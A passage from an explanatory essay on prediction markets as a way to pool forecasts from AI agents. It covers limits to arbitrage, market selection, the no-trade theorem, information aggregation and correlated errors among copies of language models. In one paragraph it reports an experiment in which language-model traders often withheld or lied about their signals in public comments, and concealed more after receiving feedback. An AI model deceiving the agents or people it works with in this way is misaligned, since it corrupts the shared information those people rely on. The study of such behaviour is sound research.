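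| After the loss | Arbitrageurs' money | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Clients restore the funds | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| Clients do nothing (a = 1) | 0.171 | 0.771 |
| Clients withdraw (a = 1.2) | 0.164 | 0.764 |

Software traders have no clients to withdraw money, so a = 1 describes them best. But in this example, withdrawals account for only about a fifth of the difference between 0.800 and 0.764. The rest arises because the arbitrageurs have lost money that nobody replaces. A program that has paid for its contracts in full can keep them when the price falls, but it has no money left to buy more.

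An operator can also unintentionally behave much like Shleifer and Vishny's clients, who withdraw money from arbitrageurs after losses. An operator who drops whichever model scored worst last month will sometimes drop one that was right about questions that had not yet been resolved.

### Mistakes that may get worse first

The danger that a wrong price becomes more wrong has a name, noise-trader risk, from De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990), in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*. Noise traders are people who mistake rumours or chart patterns for information. In the model, a risky asset pays exactly the same income r as a safe asset that always costs 1, so it should cost 1 too. But investors live for two periods and must sell to the next generation, whose noise traders will have moods of their own. The price is

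p_t = 1 + μ(ρ_t − ρ*)/(1 + r) + μρ*/r − 2γμ²σ²/( r(1 + r)² )

Here μ is the noise traders' share of the population, ρ_t is the amount by which they currently overestimate next period's price, ρ* and σ² are the mean and variance of that error, and γ measures how much investors dislike risk. The last term, which is the most important, lowers the price even if the noise traders are right on average, because every buyer risks having to sell to pessimistic noise traders. With r = 5%, μ = 0.5, γ = 1 and σ = 0.1, the average price is 0.91.

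De Long and colleagues apply this to closed-end funds, investment companies whose own shares trade on an exchange. These shares often sell for less than the value of the stocks the fund owns. The gap narrows sharply when a fund announces that holders may redeem their shares at full value, which we would expect if the gap came from fear of having to sell at a bad moment.

Noise-trader risk doesn't affect a trader who never has to sell. In the model, even one very small investor who lives forever could push the price to 1. A program can run forever, and a contract on a statement pays 0 or 1 at settlement regardless of what traders believed before then. The risk therefore disappears in a market that settles each question before opening the next. It returns if a program needs its money for other bets before settlement. It also returns in a Hayek machine, where a sub-agent must give up control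 for whatever the next bidder offers.

### Betting against a high price

An investor bets against an overpriced share by selling it short, which means borrowing it, selling it and buying it back later. Where regulators ban short selling or lenders charge a lot for it, sceptics can only stay away, and the optimists set the price. *The limits of the limits of arbitrage* (Brav, Heaton and Li, 2010) compares pricing anomalies in shares that are risky for arbitrageurs to hold with the same anomalies in safer shares, and finds a pattern consistent with this explanation.

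The anomalies were well known, such as the high later returns of cheap stocks and of stocks that had recently done well. Limits to arbitrage explained overpricing well but did not explain underpricing at all. Difficulty in selling short would produce this asymmetry, although the study sorted shares by how erratically their prices moved, not by the cost of borrowing them.

In most software markets, a trader who thinks "yes" is too expensive can push its price down by buying "no". In the Hayek machine, a sub-agent that thinks the winning bid is too high has no way to bet against it, so an excessive bid stands until its losses bankrupt the winner. Qi and colleagues give a theorem that, in situations that recur with stable payoffs, agents that keep bidding more than they can expect to earn eventually become insolvent, and the system removes them.

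### Money tied up until settlement

A trader who expects to gain 5% on a mispriced contract that settles in a year will not buy it if safe bonds pay 6%, so the price can stay wrong even if everyone knows it. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) explains that delay makes this worse because the expected gain on a contract is the same however late it settles, while the return on other investments grows with time.

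Suppose a contract pays 1 in five years if an event happens, and the event has a 95% chance of happening. Over the same period, 1 invested in bonds at 6% would grow to 1.34. Buying the contract beats the bonds only if its price is below 0.71, and buying the opposite contract beats them only if the price of the first is above 0.96. Traders who know the true probability will therefore not correct a price between 0.71 and 0.96. For an event with a 5% chance, the range is 0.04 to 0.29, so delay tends to pull prices towards the middle. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) describes the same discount in contracts with nearly certain outcomes, which trade below 1 until holders can redeem them.

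Data from Kalshi and Polymarket, two large public prediction markets, are loosely consistent with this explanation. The magazine Asterisk (2026) found that heavier trading was associated with more accurate prices among contracts lasting at least 90 days, but found no significant relationship among shorter ones. A shortage of traders willing to tie up their money for long periods would reduce accuracy most in long contracts. But popular topics also attract different traders, so trading volume may not explain the difference in accuracy.

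One remedy is to pay traders interest on the current market value of their positions, which makes it cheaper to wait for a wrong price to correct. However, the interest shrinks when a correct bet temporarily loses value. A trader who buys 1,000 contracts at $0.50 earns interest on $500 at first, but on only $250 if the price drops to $0.25.

A program has no bond to invest in unless a designer offers one, but other questions can still compete for its budget. A program that makes 5% on each of a hundred contracts, one after another, multiplies its money by about 130. If it puts the same money into a single contract that settles after the hundredth, it makes 5% once. A program with more good bets than it can fund will therefore choose the ones that settle soonest, and prices on slow questions will go uncorrected. Logical induction eases the shortage somewhat, because its budgeting step frees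 money once a gain is certain, even before the contract settles.

### Thirty-six questions

Finite wealth is the one limit to arbitrage that applies to every software market. Suppose each statement in a series has an 80% chance of being true. One trader knows this but has only a thousandth of the market's wealth, and everyone else thinks the chance is 50%. If all of them are Kelly bettors, the price starts at 0.5003.

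Each settlement multiplies the trader's wealth, relative to the majority's, by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 if the statement is true and by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 if it is false. The average growth in logarithms is

0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.193

The trader must close a gap of a factor of 999, whose natural logarithm is 6.91. This takes about 36 settled questions (6.91 / 0.193).

| Settled questions | Trader's share of wealth | Price |
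|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.500 |
| 12 | 1% | 0.503 |
| 24 | 9% | 0.528 |
| 36 | 51% | 0.652 |
| 48 | 91% | 0.774 |
| 60 | 99% | 0.797 |

For the first 24 questions, an observer would hardly notice that anyone in the market knew better. The table also assumes that the trader has average luck, with 29 of the 36 statements turning out true. But about one time in eleven, 25 or fewer are true, and the trader then has at most half a percent of the wealth.

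The number of questions a trader needs depends much less on starting wealth than on the size of the disagreement. With a millionth of the wealth, the trader needs 72 questions, only twice as many as with a thousandth. If ten traders start with equal wealth and one of them is right, that one needs 12. But if the true probability is 0.55 and the trader knows it, growth falls to 0.005 per question, and a trader with a thousandth of the wealth needs nearly 1,400. A market with few settled questions can therefore correct large mistakes, but hardly any small ones.

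Charging for computation can stop an accurate trader from ever correcting the price. Suppose the market's total wealth is 1,000, the accurate trader has 1, and each forecast costs it 0.2 in computing time. It has 0.8 left to bet, which typically grows by a factor of 1.21, leaving it with 0.97, so it loses money even though its forecast is accurate. If it had started with 10, it would have 9.8 to bet and would end with about 11.9. The rent in Qi and colleagues' economy and the computing charges in Ngo's sketch could both have this effect on newcomers, although they also remove traders that contribute nothing.

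### When accurate traders take over the wealth

Economists call the process in this example market selection. *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs* (Massari, 2017) summarizes the main results, which Sandroni published in 2000 and Blume and Easley in 2006. A trader's share of wealth tends to zero whenever some other trader is more accurate, provided that traders can bet on every outcome, total wealth stays within fixed bounds, and all traders are equally patient. Massari adds that, with equal patience, a trader's share tends to zero if and only if its beliefs are less accurate than those that Bayes' law would produce by combining all the traders' beliefs. For Kelly bettors, that combination is the market price, so a trader survives only if its beliefs are at least as accurate as the price.

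Copying the most successful trader does not guarantee a trader's survival. In Massari's example, two equally accurate traders take turns in the lead forever, and a third always copies the leader. The third switches only after the new leader has pulled ahead, so it loses a little at every change. These losses add up to ruin, even without trading costs. An operator who always hands decisions to the model with the best record runs a similar risk.

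To work out when a more patient trader outlasts a more accurate one, Blume and Easley give each trader a survival index,

s_i = ln β_i − I(ρ_i)

where β_i is the fraction of wealth the trader reinvests each period (for a trader with logarithmic utility) and I(ρ_i) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its beliefs from the truth. Any trader whose index is below the highest one vanishes. Suppose the true probability is 0.7. A trader who knows this and reinvests 95% has an index of −0.051, while a trader who believes 0.6 and reinvests 98% has an index of −0.042. The second trader ends up with all the wealth, and the price settles at 0.6. Programs don't consume their wealth, but a system that charges more for better forecasts has much the same effect as impatience on the programs that make them.

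*Learning in Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) studies traders that learn as they trade. It measures a trader's regret, which is how far the logarithm of the trader's wealth falls below what it would have been using the best fixed forecast chosen with hindsight. A trader survives only if its regret never exceeds a rival's by more than some fixed amount. General-purpose learning algorithms can fail this test even if they keep regret to roughly the logarithm of the number of questions, which is considered excellent in machine learning because the regret per question tends to zero. If a trader's regret is half that logarithm, its wealth relative to that of a rival who knows the odds falls to about a hundredth after 10,000 questions.

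A Bayesian trader with a finite list of hypotheses does better if the truth is on the list, because its regret stays bounded. If the truth is missing, even if one hypothesis is very close to it, the Bayesian's share of the wealth tends to zero against any learner whose regret per question tends to zero. This can take a long time. In one simulation, the true probability was 0.7 and the Bayesian's nearest hypothesis was 0.8. The Bayesian held half the wealth for about half of the first 10,000 rounds, but its rival, which had 0.7 among its options, held almost all of it after a million rounds.

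Losing a trader of this kind does the price little harm if the winner's forecasts are better. It becomes dangerous when the odds change, which these theorems assume doesn't happen. Suppose two Kelly bettors start with equal wealth, one believing the probability is 0.8 and the other 0.5, and the first is right for 500 questions. The second is left with about e^(−96) of the total wealth. If the true probability then moves to 0.5, the log of the second trader's wealth relative to the first's rises by about 0.22 per question on average, so the second needs about 430 questions to catch up. Guaranteeing every trader at least a thousandth of the wealth would cut that to about 31, but it would also always give some weight to bad traders.

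In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) tested selection on language models. Three agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 bet on a hidden binary state in a pool, where those who backed the right outcome shared all the stakes. Each agent received a different signal about the state. One signal was always right, one was wrong 10% of the time, and one was wrong 25% of the time. After 40 rounds, the agent with the perfect signal held at least 99.9% of the wealth in all five runs. This is expected in theory, which predicts that if all the agents bet according to their beliefs, the best-informed one will typically lead the second-best by roughly 440,000 to 1.

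In a second test, two agents with identical signals should have stayed equally rich, but they did so in only two of the four runs that Qian could score. The agents tended to bet everything on one outcome, and an agent that did this and was wrong even once lost all its money and could never recover. Kelly bettors risk everything only when they are certain, so a market of them would select for accuracy, while a market of language models can select for luck.

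### Questions that never settle

All of this correction happens when bets settle. If an operator can check only one question in ten and cancels the bets on the rest, the trader with a thousandth of the wealth needs about 360 questions instead of 36. If nobody can ever check a kind of question, the wealth traders earned on other questions determines its price.

Suppose trader A is slightly better than trader B at questions that settle within a day, so that the logarithm of the ratio of A's wealth to B's rises by 0.05 per question. After a hundred questions, A has more than 99% of their combined wealth. The market then opens a question that will never settle. A gives it a probability of 0.3 and B gives it 0.9, so the price is 0.304. That price is sensible if skill at quick questions carries over to the hard one, but no settlement will ever show whether it does. Separate budgets for each subject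 would stop A from using its winnings there, but then the weights on the hard subject would stay where the designer first set them.

A method from mathematics lets a market settle more questions. If a statement can be verified, such as "this program eventually stops", the market can pay the contract holder when somebody verifies it. If a statement can only be refuted, such as "this program never stops", the market can pay the holder at once and take the money back if somebody refutes it. But no finite number of examples can confirm or refute some statements, such as "there are infinitely many primes". A logical inductor pays on such a statement when its axioms prove it, so the price depends on the choice of axioms.

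One proposal replaces the missing settlement with a game between the contract's seller and its holder. The statement about primes says that for every number there is a larger prime, so the seller names a number and the holder must answer with a larger prime, which anyone can check. The holder can always win by searching long enough. Under this proposal, prices provably tend to 1 when the holder has a computable winning strategy and to 0 when the seller has one. The proposal does not determine the price when neither side has such a strategy.

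The game also turns the price into the probability that the traders will find winning moves, which can be low for a true statement if the moves are hard to find. Because traders may have to pay money back later, the market can no longer check that a trader is solvent by looking at its cash. The method also needs moves that somebody can check, and many everyday questions have none. For example, if the question is whether a suspect committed an old murder, traders can bet only on related questions that will be settled, such as what a future investigation will find.

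## Private information that never reaches the price

In the previous section, at least one trader knew that the price was wrong. A market can also fail when no single trader knows the price is wrong, because the information that would correct it is spread among several of them.

### Two traders with one bit each

Suppose traders A and B each get a bit, 0 or 1, from separate fair coin tosses, and neither sees the other's bit. A contract pays 1 if the bits differ. Whichever bit a trader holds, the other trader's bit is equally likely to match or differ, so each trader gives the contract a one-half probability of paying. At a price of 0.50, neither has a reason to buy or sell, so the price stays there however long the market is open.

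In *The Wisdom of a Confused Crowd*, Mailath and Samuelson (2019) describe a version with any number of agents, who must predict whether all their bits agree. The agents learn nothing from announcing their beliefs to one another, however often they do so, but they would know the answer at once if they announced their bits.

The example depends on the coins being fair. If A's coin lands on 1 with probability 0.51, and both traders know this, B values the contract at 0.51 when holding a 0 and at 0.49 when holding a 1. B's first trade then reveals its bit, and A can move the price to 0 or 1. But B has little reason to make that trade. Under the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) with b = 100, B can expect to earn 0.02, while A earns about 69 from the next trade. A fee of 0.03 would keep B out of the market.

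Economists call a contract separable if rational traders can't get stuck like this. Under the definition used in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026), a contract is not separable if, for some prior belief and some price, every trader expects the contract to pay exactly that price whatever the trader privately knows, although the true value is different. The contract on differing bits meets this condition at a price of 0.50. The economist Michael Ostrovsky proved that, for separable contracts, rational traders in a market like the LMSR eventually bring the price to the true value, whatever the opening price.

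A contract that pays for only one combination of bits is always separable. If the market offered a contract that pays when both bits are 1, a trader with a 0 would push its price down to 0 and a trader with a 1 would push it up to 0.50, so the other trader could infer the first trader's bit from the price. The choice of contracts can therefore determine whether private information reaches the price.

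A logical inductor should eventually overcome this failure if efficient programs can compute the bits. It prices every sentence, including sentences about each bit, and its traders include programs that combine the two bits. A market with a single contract and a few specialized traders has neither safeguard.

### Why informed traders may refuse to trade

Milgrom and Stokey's *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982) begins with a grain trader who receives a private report on the crop halfway through the growing season and wonders whether to speculate on it. Their no-trade theorem implies that, under certain assumptions, the trader cannot profit from the report because nobody would take the other side of the trade.

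They illustrate the reasoning with an even-odds bet in which A wins 1 from B if the answer to a question is yes and loses 1 to B if it is no. A hidden signal between 1 and 5 gives information about the answer.

| Signal | Probability of the signal | Probability of "yes" given the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

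A can't tell a signal of 1 from 2, or 3 from 4. B can't tell 2 from 3, or 4 from 5. Suppose the signal is 3. A knows only that it is 3 or 4, which makes "yes" two thirds likely. B knows only that it is 2 or 3, which makes "no" two thirds likely, so both want to bet.

Now suppose each considers why the other is willing to bet. If the signal were 1, B would know it and refuse. So if A sees "1 or 2" and B accepts, the signal must be 2, and A will probably lose. A therefore refuses whenever it sees "1 or 2", and B refuses on "4 or 5" for the same reason. A, who sees "3 or 4", can then work out that B would refuse at 4. The bet can only go ahead if the signal is 3, where the odds are even, so neither expects to gain and any dislike of risk is enough to stop them.

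The theorem needs four premises, and software can satisfy all of them:

- The traders have no other reason to trade, such as insurance. This usually holds for programs, which have no harvest to protect.
- No trader enjoys risk. This is true of Kelly bettors.
- The traders agree on what each signal would mean, although they may have started with different opinions about the answer. Copies of one language model that read different documents probably come close to this.
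- It is common knowledge that everyone accepts the trade, meaning that each trader knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. This takes traders who reason about one another. The Kelly bettors that Beygelzimer and colleagues analysed don't do so, since they take the price as given, and they would happily make the bet above.

Sub-agents that share a prior and reason well about one another might therefore never trade. Milgrom and Stokey prove that even without trades, prices could change to reflect everything the traders know. They add that explaining how the information gets into the prices requires a model of how prices form. The economics blog Uneasy Money, in *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021), objects that the theorem's assumptions rule out such a model, because they already include every trader being able to calculate the equilibrium price.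 The objection matters more for software than for economic theory, because a designer has to write a program that produces the price, and if nobody bets, settlement can't move wealth towards the accurate traders.

The theorem does not apply when the market maker is subsidized. The LMSR program accepts every trade and on average loses money to informed traders, so a trader has no need to wonder why it sells. In the example, A could buy from it until the price reached 0.67, and B could then take A's purchase into account. A market of Kelly bettors with only an auctioneer has no subsidy, so trading continues only while the bettors disagree about what the evidence means or fail to consider why others are betting.

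### Who pays for the information

The no-trade theorem assumes that traders already have private information. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) ask why anyone would pay to get it. In their model, an asset's return is the sum of two random parts, θ and ε. Anyone can pay a cost c to learn θ, but nobody can learn ε in advance. Traders who don't pay try to infer θ from the price. Everyone trades at the same price, and each trader considers itself too small to affect it.

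If the price revealed θ completely, a trader who had paid for θ would do no better than one who read it off the price for free, so everyone would stop paying. But if nobody pays, the price reveals nothing, and the first trader to buy θ can profit if c is low enough. In that case the market has no equilibrium, a result known as the Grossman–Stiglitz paradox.

Noise resolves it. If the supply of the asset varies at random, traders can't tell whether a high price reflects good news or a small supply, and those who paid keep some of their advantage. When some traders pay and others don't, the squared correlation between the price and θ is

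ρ² = 1 − (e^(2ac) − 1)/n

where a measures the traders' aversion to risk and n is the variance of θ divided by that of ε. With a = n = 1, a cost of 0.1 gives 0.78 and a cost of 0.2 gives 0.51. Above about 0.35, nobody pays. Surprisingly, the amount of noise doesn't appear in the formula. More noise makes information more profitable, so more traders buy it, and the two effects cancel exactly.

A logical inductor avoids the paradox because it never charges its traders for computation. Ngo's sketch, in which traders pay for computing time, could run into it if all the traders bet at one clearing price. An LMSR market is less likely to, because a trader who pays for information can use it before the price reveals it. With b = 100 and a price of 0.50, a forecast that will justify a move to either 0.90 or 0.10 is worth about 37 to the first trader who buys it, and nothing to the second. Smaller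 corrections earn much less. A trader who believes 0.95 when the price is 0.90 expects to earn only 1.7, so research that leads to a correction of that size is worth buying only if it costs less than that.

The problem is worse when pieces of information are useful only together. If each bit in the first example cost something, neither trader would buy one, because a single bit earns nothing. A trader who bought both could earn 69.

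### Traders with different models of the world

People do trade in prediction markets, so some premise of the no-trade theorem must fail. Mailath and Samuelson consider the possibility that traders have different models of the world. Someone who predicts share prices from company accounts and someone who predicts them from charts may both use their own data perfectly, while each thinks the other's data are mostly irrelevant. Such traders have a reason to bet against each other, but their different models also generally prevent the market from combining everything they know.

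In one of their examples, the state of the world consists of two fair bits. Agent 1's model contains only the first bit and agent 2's only the second. Each agent sees its own bit and knows exactly how often the event has occurred for each value of that bit.

| First bit, second bit | True probability | Agent 1's belief | Agent 2's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.875 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 0, 1 | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
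| 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 1, 1 | 0.875 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

These agents' beliefs reveal their bits, unlike those in the example with differing bits. Agent 1 can infer the second bit from agent 2's belief but ignores it as irrelevant. In every row, the true probability lies outside the range of the two beliefs, so no weighted average can reach it. A market of Kelly bettors would stay between 0.50 and 0.56 however settlement divided the wealth. To reach the true probability, it would need a third trader whose model contained both bits.

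Mailath and Samuelson prove that agents fail to pool all their private information in at least some states whenever their models don't overlap, each model is incomplete, and the models together contain exactly what is needed to determine the event. They also show that giving one agent more information can make another's predictions worse. In their example, one agent's belief at first reveals a fact that another agent needs. When the first agent learns something more, its belief changes in response, and the other agent can no longer infer the original fact from it.

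The positive results require models that have enough in common. In a large crowd, the average belief comes close to the truth if most members' models contain the important variables, even if each member has seen very little of the data. This happens because members with good models outnumber the rest, not because they persuade them. The published version, *Learning under Diverse World Views* (2020), says only that agents with different models will "often" fail to reach common or correct beliefs.

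Designers of software markets therefore face a trade-off. Copies of one model are likely to interpret evidence the same way, so they can learn from one another's trades, but they have little reason to trade without a subsidy. Models with different training have more reason to trade, but they may ignore the information in one another's trades.

### Three language models and four puzzles

Galanis tested whether language models can infer one another's information from a price. Three agents, each starting with £1,000, trade in turn through an LMSR market maker with b = 100. They bet on whether a company's profits will exceed a million, which depends on three yes-or-no signals, such as whether sales in a certain country were high. Each signal is "yes" with probability one half. The agents know the rules and who has seen which signals. They also receive a calculation of how far various trades would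 move the price.

In the first three puzzles, each agent sees one signal. In the hardest puzzle, each agent sees the other two agents' signals but not its own. The table gives the price after each of the first three trades if all agents reason perfectly and trade until the price matches their own beliefs. The last column, which follows from the same rules, gives the final price if every agent uses only the signals it sees and ignores the other agents' trades.

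| Puzzle | Contract pays if | Actual signals | Prices with perfect reasoning | Final price if agents ignore one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two are yes | All yes | 0.75, 1, 1 | 0.75 |
| Medium | All three are yes | Third is no | 0.25, 0.50, 0 | 0 |
| Hard | All three are yes | All yes | 0.25, 0.50, 1 | 0.25 |
| Very hard | Exactly two are yes | All yes | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.50 |

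The very hard puzzle is a version of a well-known one about people who can see whether others' faces are dirty but not their own. The first agent sees two yeses and sets the price at 0.50, because in that case the contract pays only if the agent's own signal is no. If it had seen two noes, it would have set the price at 0, so everyone now knows that the second and third signals aren't both no. The second agent also sees two yeses and leaves the price at 0.50. The third agent can now work out its own signal. If that signal were no, the second agent would have seen a yes and a no, known that its own signal was yes, and raised the price to 1. The third agent therefore has to infer from an unchanged price that all three signals are yes and the contract is worthless.

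All four contracts are separable, so perfectly rational traders would find all four answers. The first 1,772 markets, run in January 2026, used eight models, ranging from small open ones to Gemini 3 Flash. Galanis scored each market by the log loss of its last price. The median market's final probability for the correct outcome was nearly 1 in the easy and medium puzzles, about 0.73 in the hard one and 0.50 in the very hard one. The agents had trouble when a puzzle required more than two levels of reasoning about others, and experiments with people have found a similar limit.

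In April 2026, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the table, a final price counts as correct if it is within 0.1 of the true value, undecided if it is between 0.4 and 0.6 away, and confidently wrong if it is more than 0.9 away.

| Puzzle | Correct, January | Correct, April | Undecided, January | Undecided, April | Confidently wrong, January | Confidently wrong, April |
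|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 68.5% | 80.6% | 3.9% | 0% | 5.8% | 0% |
| Medium | 69.3% | 100% | 4.6% | 0% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Hard | 44.0% | 51.4% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 26.4% | 18.8% |
| Very hard | 18.7% | 16.7% | 37.6% | 66.0% | 30.3% | 10.4% |

The newer models did better on the three easier puzzles. On the very hard one, they were right no more often, but prices near 0.50 replaced most of the confident errors. This is better for anyone who acts on the price, since 0.50 at least doesn't mislead. It is also the price we would expect from agents that use their own signals correctly and learn nothing from one another.

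The perfect score on the medium puzzle is weaker evidence of inference than it looks, because the third agent always trades last and holds a "no" that settles the question by itself. The easy and hard puzzles are more informative, because agents that ignored one another would end at 0.75 and 0.25. Some successes on those puzzles may still be luck, since each puzzle used only one combination of signals. Teams of weaker models ended near 0.75 on average in both the hard and the very hard puzzle, although the right price was 1 in one and 0 in the other.

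Changing the market's rules made little difference. Nine rounds of trading worked no better than three. Telling agents to plan for future rounds didn't help either, although the experiment could rule out only large effects on the average error. The opening price had no effect on average, but in the very hard puzzle, the worst markets did even worse when it was closer to the truth.

In half of the markets, the agents could post public comments. This didn't measurably improve accuracy, which is more surprising because three honest comments would have solved any of the puzzles. The agents' private notes averaged about 84 words and their public comments 40, and agents often withheld their signals or lied about them, according to a model's assessment of the comments. They were more open in rounds 3, 6 and 9, when some of the markets ended, even if they knew that theirs would continue. The first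 two traders revealed little on their own last turns, when they had nothing to lose by being honest.

Feedback didn't make prices more accurate either. Before another 1,728 markets, Galanis told the agents what the earlier markets had shown, including that smarter agents earned more and that comments had no effect on accuracy. The agents concealed more after hearing this.

If the agents had reasoned perfectly, the market maker's subsidy would have given them an average profit of £25 each. Instead, they lost an average of £46, so the operator made money because the agents had moved prices away from the truth. Teams with higher scores on a general index of model ability had lower average errors, mainly because they avoided extreme mistakes. Models have continued to improve since April, so newer ones may do better on the hardest puzzle, but a subsidy and a separable contract clearly weren't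 enough to get accurate prices from the models that Galanis tested.

### Sharing the information directly

One reason to use markets to combine what people know is that people can't copy the contents of their heads. Software agents often can, so an operator could show all three signals to every agent, and each could solve the hardest puzzle by counting them. Sharing the information directly is probably better than a market when it consists of a few short documents that one model can read.

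However, the operator would have to share the information, because agents that profit from what they know have a reason to keep it private, as the comments in Galanis's markets show. If the operator collects the information and gives it to everyone, the agents lose their reason to pay for it, which is the problem Grossman and Stiglitz described. The operator must then decide what is worth finding out and pay for it directly, whereas a subsidized market leaves that decision to the traders.

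Sharing also doesn't help members whose models can't use what they receive. In Mailath and Samuelson's example, each agent already knows both bits, but they still predict between 0.50 and 0.56. Some knowledge is also hard to share. A trader in a logical inductor may be a program that detects a pattern, and a language model may have learned from millions of examples that it can't list. Both can still express what they know by betting.

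When members share all their information, they lose much of the disagreement that a market relies on. Members that run on the same model and read the same documents tend to reach the same conclusion, even when it is wrong. Their bets then reveal little about which of them to trust, and the price is roughly what one model would have estimated alone.

An operator can also pay for each piece of information separately. In the example with two bits, it could add a contract on each bit to the one on whether they differ. With b = 100, a trader earns 69 for moving the price of its own bit from 0.50 to the truth, and whoever then combines the two prices earns another 69. The operator pays about 208 in total. With only the contract on whether the bits differ, nobody traded, so the operator paid nothing but also learned nothing. Each trader would still prefer the other to go first, because the one that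 waits can collect the reward for combining the bits as well as the reward for its own bit.

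## Correlated errors: many models that count as few

Members of a group can make the same mistake without being in contact. If a language model picked up a popular misconception in training, ten copies of it will probably repeat the misconception in separate conversations. This tendency to be wrong on the same questions is called correlated error. Hiding members' answers from one another can prevent herding, in which members copy each other, but not correlated error, which is present before they see any answers.

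### What ten forecasters are worth

Averaging works because some forecasts are too high, others are too low, and the errors partly cancel. Suppose each of N forecasts has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The error of their average then has variance

(σ²/N) · (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With independent errors this would be σ²/N. The effective number of forecasters is the number of independent forecasters whose average would be as reliable as that of the correlated group:

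N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

As N grows, N_eff approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. With ρ = 0.70, a group of ten or a thousand forecasters counts as about 1.4 independent ones.

| Correlation | 3 forecasters | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

For questions with right and wrong answers, researchers usually score each model 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, then correlate the scores of two models. The scores can correlate just because some questions are harder than others. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) attributes the correlation between repeated samples from one model to these differences in difficulty. It also shows that the accuracy of a vote among a very large number of such samples equals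 the share of questions on which the model's most frequent answer is correct.

Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time. The first has a 70% chance of being right on every question, and its copies err independently, so a majority vote of eleven copies is right 92% of the time. The second is always right on 70% of the questions and always wrong on the others, so a vote of eleven copies is right 70% of the time, the same as one copy.

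### Ten copies in one market

Begin and colleagues ran their market with ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The traders chose between one true and one false answer to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70. The market was right 67.6% of the time, and a single copy was right 70.2% of the time. The uncertainty on the market's figure is about five points, so the market wasn't clearly worse than one copy, but it showed no gain in accuracy from the nine extra traders.

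Larger markets did not help either. In a separate set of runs with 5, 10, 20 and 40 traders, accuracy was 67.6%, 68.0%, 66.0% and 69.6%, and the effective number of forecasters stayed between 1.4 and 1.5.

These traders could see the price, which may have added a little to their agreement through herding, but most of the correlation was there without it. In runs where each copy answered alone, the correlation between copies of Llama was still 0.59, and the average over four model families was 0.68.

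### What preference training changes

Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference training, a late stage of training in which a model learns to favour the answers that people or other models preferred. They studied one method, direct preference optimization, by comparing three pairs of models, each pair being the same model saved before and after it. Two pairs are Tulu 3 models from the Allen Institute for AI, and the third comes from a group at Princeton.

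| Model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Princeton, 8 billion parameters | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

The rise is large in every pair. The Princeton figures are the hardest to interpret because a model that scores 54% on two-option questions is mostly guessing, and guesses don't correlate.

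The same worry applies less strongly to the other two pairs. A model whose accuracy on a question rises from 60% to 95% has become more consistent, which can raise the correlation between its copies. But a large vote among those copies would have got the question right even at 60%. Preference training may therefore mostly remove random variation that averaging would have removed anyway. It may also turn some questions from usually right to usually wrong, which would be real damage, but a correlation can't distinguish the two effects. Most operators would accept the change in the larger Tulu model, where ten copies counted as 1.9 forecasters before preference training and 1.3 after it, but each copy was right ten percentage points more often.

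The effective number can be misleading because copies of a model can become more independent by making more random mistakes. This happened in experiments with temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. When the temperature rose from 0.3 to 1.5, ten copies of Llama went from counting as 1.2 forecasters to counting as 3.4, but a single copy's score fell from 71.2% to 61.9%.

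Other ways of making the traders differ did less harm. When Begin and colleagues gave the ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 and accuracy went from 70.4% to 73.2%, a difference well within the noise. Running the copies at different temperatures reduced the correlation about as much but lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. Models from different families had an average correlation of 0.40, so ten of them would count as 2.2 independent models.

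All the markets in this study used small open models, and only the comparison of training stages went up to 70 billion parameters. A test of popular misconceptions probably produces more shared errors than most tests. Two-option questions also make it harder for a group of models to reach the right answer, since all the models that are wrong must give the same wrong answer.

### Errors that averaging leaves alone

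Estimates of quantities separate random variation from shared error more cleanly than right-or-wrong answers do. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, used Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of numbers that nobody knows offhand, such as how many piano tuners work in a city. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 problems and measured errors in powers of ten. The error of answer k to question j is

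e_jk = μ + c_j + u_jk

Here μ is the model's overall bias, c_j is the additional error that all its answers to question j have in common, and u_jk is particular to one answer. If A is the variance of c_j over the questions and B is the average variance of u_jk, the mean squared error of an average of N answers is

μ² + A + B/N

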